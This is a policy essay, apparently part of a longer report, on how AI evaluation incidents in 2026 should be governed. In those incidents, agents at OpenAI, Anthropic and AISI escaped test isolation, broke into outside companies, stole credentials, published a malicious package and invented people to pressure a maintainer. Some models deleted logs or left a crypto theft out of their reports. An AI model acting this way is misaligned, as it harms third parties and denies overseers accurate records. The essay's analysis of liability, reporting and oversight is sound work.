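OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether Dana may use their models for her test, but neither company needs an outsider's approval for its own tests. The British government runs similar tests through AISI. During tests by these three organizations in 2026, agents attacked people and companies that had never agreed to take part.

An outsider whose test touched other people's computers would have to explain what the test was for, why it involved those computers, and what happened to the owners' data. AI developers and governments should meet at least the same standard, because they use stronger models with fewer safeguards and run far more tests. They also have the resources to write plans, keep logs and bring in reviewers, which many amateurs don't.

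### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, then went looking for the answers to their test. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Over the next few days they collected login credentials, took a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers. The agents also took over part of OpenAI's own research network and, by OpenAI's count (2026), entered four accounts on other services.

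Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company announced it on July 16. OpenAI discovered its part only after an alert on July 19, and disclosed it on July 21. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized it was responsible. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize what this meant. OpenAI has since locked away the main model, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring.

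Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. In all three, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

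In four runs of one test, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, it published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used. In the third case, a research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

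The first search missed a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In July, Anthropic had described the earlier cases mainly as operational failures, because Claude treated the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

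Anthropic paused its hacking tests and built a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the model carries it out, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also asks outside evaluators to confirm that a test environment is isolated, check that each task has a solution, and tell the model which systems it may not touch.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the test's limits, in 10 of 122 runs, between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

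AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and said it had found no real-world harm from it. It is tightening network limits and adding live monitoring, and its staff must now justify each decision to allow internet access.

### Careless tests and false claims

No published evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI falsely claimed to be doing research. The break-ins also gave them nothing they plausibly wanted. OpenAI, for example, was trying to measure hacking ability, and an agent that steals the answers spoils the measurement. On the five comparisons drawn from the whaling and explosives cases, the organizations did worst on handling, because they did not take the care such capable agents needed.

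The explosives case *Flint* showed, however, that sincerity is not enough. An institution that is a genuine tester can still owe its victims an explanation and compensation.

An institution can also give a false account without lying. Anthropic's July explanation relied heavily on what Claude had written about its own situation, and the company later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that some of OpenAI's models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate incident in which an OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. An institution therefore can't vouch for its own tests unless it has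 records that its agents cannot edit.

Governments have lied about research before. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which allows work on germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It then hid much of a huge weapons program inside Biopreparat, an organization that supposedly developed civilian medicines and vaccines. Western governments learned how large the program was from scientists who defected. Checking permits, credentials or logs would not have exposed it, because the Soviet state controlled all of them.

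### Research exclusions in Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act has two broad exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the work must still comply with other EU laws.

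Article 2(6) is difficult for a company that sells AI to meet because research must be the "sole" purpose. OpenAI could argue that the main model in the Hugging Face incident qualifies because it was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. But if OpenAI used what it learned from the prototype to build products, research was probably not its only purpose. Article 2(8) is easier to meet because it depends on when the work happens. A company testing a product purely for profit can use it without claiming a scientific or safety purpose.

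The exception for real-world testing does not clearly cover the break-ins. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI and Anthropic can say they planned only simulated tests and nobody intended the agents to attack strangers. A regulator could reply that the agents were working on real systems regardless of the plan, but the definition's reference to an intended purpose favors the companies. AISI's decision to allow internet access looks more like real-world testing, but AISI is a British government body outside the EU.

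The Taiwanese news story *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews the EU AI Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed official at the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for these models, replied that the Act could apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, and pointed out that Hugging Face has European customers.

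Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) alone is better, because the wording does not make the exclusion depend on whether a test goes wrong. But the Commission also has an argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models in Europe, so failing to foresee that agents might escape could breach that duty even if Article 2(8) excludes the test itself.

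The Commission has not opened a formal investigation as of December 6, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office sent the companies formal questions because it considered their voluntary documents insufficient. A second round asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission had both replies by late November but refused to publish the number of incidents.

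Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exclusion. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

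New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models, exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. A college therefore could not extend the exemption to a company's commercial project by lending its name. The exemption has little practical effect for now, since few colleges can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover. It also does not authorize a college to access anyone's computer without permission.

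Accreditation is a poor way to separate research from business, because a university's research can also be part of its business, as in *Madey v. Duke University*. An unaccredited nonprofit could do the same work and get no exemption. New York would do better to exempt research projects that meet stated safety conditions, whoever runs them.

### Criminal liability for a break-in by an agent

A person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a federal crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. Convicting a company whose agent did so without instructions is much harder. The main offenses in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, including one that punishes reckless damage, require someone to access a computer intentionally. A prosecutor would have to show that starting the test amounted to intentional access, or that someone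 at the company knew where the agents were going and let them continue.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as going ahead despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That standard is stricter than the usual American definition, under which a reckless person consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer could meet the usual definition even if it thought a break-in was unlikely.

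Calo adds that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that a company could have anticipated such an incident, now that one has happened. In early July, OpenAI could plausibly say that it had not expected its agents to attack another company, although the signs its staff saw in May weaken that claim. A developer that repeats the same test next year without better isolation will not have that excuse. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, foreseeability would matter most in a negligence lawsuit, where the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

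Porcaro would avoid much of this argument by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives. Someone who does this kind of activity generally has to pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. This rule would work well when a large developer breaks in, because the victim would not have to prove what the developer was thinking or pay experts to find its mistakes. It would work less well for independent testers, because a single accident could bankrupt them. Requiring insurance above a certain level of risk would help, if insurers were willing to sell it.

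No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents. The Coalfire testers went to jail despite their letter of permission. Intent explains part of this difference, because the testers meant to enter the courthouse. But if Dana's agent escaped from her computer and broke into a company, she should get the same benefit of the doubt as OpenAI, though an investigator who had never heard of her might not give it.

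### Whether "safety" can cover other work

An institution that is sincere about doing research may still use the word "safety" for work whose main purpose is to make models more powerful or more useful to the military. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organizations have taken terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from engineering and weakened them. In their view, this makes AI systems look safe enough for military use before anyone has shown that they are.

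Khlaaf and West's best evidence is the comparison with nuclear power. Nuclear engineers judged a reactor against a stated limit on risk, and one of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought technical experts should estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should help decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that governments have set no comparable limits for AI, so developers choose their own and then announce that they have met them. This is a good reason to distrust the label "safety," but it does not show that any particular evaluation was secretly military work.

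The Hugging Face incident is more specific evidence that safety and capability work can mix. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the main model to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, and used it only for internal research. OpenAI says it runs hacking tests partly to choose safeguards for deployment, but it never planned to release this model. The results might still have helped it prepare for later models, and agents that work inside the company need safeguards too. OpenAI could settle the doubt about the test's purpose by naming the decision it was meant to inform.

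Developers answer the general charge by saying that safety and capability research overlap. Anthropic argues that it has to know what a model can do before it can design suitable safeguards. It has deliberately trained a model in 80 settings where the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside companies and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The training produced a more dangerous model, but Anthropic did it to learn whether flawed training causes such behavior, which is a safety question.

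The reply is right about the overlap, so calling a test "safety" work doesn't establish its purpose. A better method, taken from the whaling judgment, is to ask whether the research question alone justifies the amount of work. If an AI company needs 1,000 runs to answer a safety question but performs 10,000 because the rest provide useful training data, the other 9,000 are product development. The company should separately justify any danger those runs create.

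### Independent investigators

A company that investigates itself controls both the evidence and the conclusions. OpenAI therefore invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI and mostly studied the week of July 7 to 13. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

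This is useful, but six days is very little time for an incident involving roughly 700 agents. OpenAI also chose the investigators and could decline to invite them again. METR's agreement with Anthropic is stronger because it initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The agreement helped even before METR started work, because Anthropic found the January case while preparing its transcripts.

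AISI also plans a review by METR, so the same nonprofit may examine all three institutions while some of its staff work inside the companies. Even if METR is entirely honest, any blind spot it has would affect every investigation. A public body with the power to demand logs, like the agencies that investigate plane crashes, would depend less on invitations. Casar (2026), an American congressman, complained in September that Anthropic had refused to release its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, but a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel a company to release logs or answer questions.

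### Incident reports

The institutions told their victims fairly soon after discovering the intrusions, but some of the discoveries came months late:

| Incident | Began | Who noticed | Institution knew of its role | Victims heard from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face's staff | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, in a later search | July 24 | From July 27 |
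| Anthropic's January case | January | Anthropic, in a later search | August | By September |
| AISI | July 25 | AISI's security staff | July 28 | GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, before August 4 |

Belgium gives independent security researchers 24 hours to send a first notice if they want legal protection. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, to notify the affected companies in its first three cases. The delay was not outrageous, but the companies needed to know quickly that someone had their credentials. A company with a security department can reasonably be held to the same 24-hour deadline as an independent researcher.

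An institution's reports also leave out whatever it has not noticed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face on May 13. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers said the probing went beyond what the company had described. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff reportedly learned of their agents' role only after an outside group had found it.

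California requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that exposes data may not qualify on that ground. A better rule would cover any unauthorized access to someone else's system during a test. It would require the developer to notify the system's owner within a day, send a fuller report to a public authority, and preserve the logs.

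### Outside approval

Requiring approval beforehand would probably have prevented some of these incidents. A reviewer could have asked Anthropic and Irregular to prove that their tests had no internet connection, which is a simple check. The reviewer could also have asked AISI why its agents needed open access and what would stop them from contacting strangers.

OpenAI's case is less certain, because the agents exploited software flaws that no reviewer would have known about. But a good reviewer might have noticed that no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI could have justified including them to measure a stronger model, but the reviewer could have required a point at which the agents had to give up.

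Companies need this kind of outside check partly because they do not always hold themselves to the standards they set for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors used Claude without its biological weapons filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious requests. It was meant only for internal use, so the contractors' access looks like a mistake rather than a pretext. Still, Anthropic demands much more evidence from a small security firm that applies for Red Team Access than it did for these contractors.

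A reviewer can't approve every run when a developer performs hundreds of thousands, but could approve each type of test, including its isolation, limits and stopping rules, and inspect a random sample of runs. Tests that only involve asking a model questions need little more than a standard form. A test of an agent that can run code and has reduced safeguards should not start until someone outside the team has tried to find a way out of the agent's environment.

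The reviewer also has to be independent of the institution whose research it reviews. AISI is well qualified to review an AI company's plan, but it should not be the only body that approves its own tests. If a British minister authorizes their own officials to test image models, Parliament could require an outside inspector to review the permission and report any refusal to provide records. Japan's whaling permits came before a court only because another government sued.
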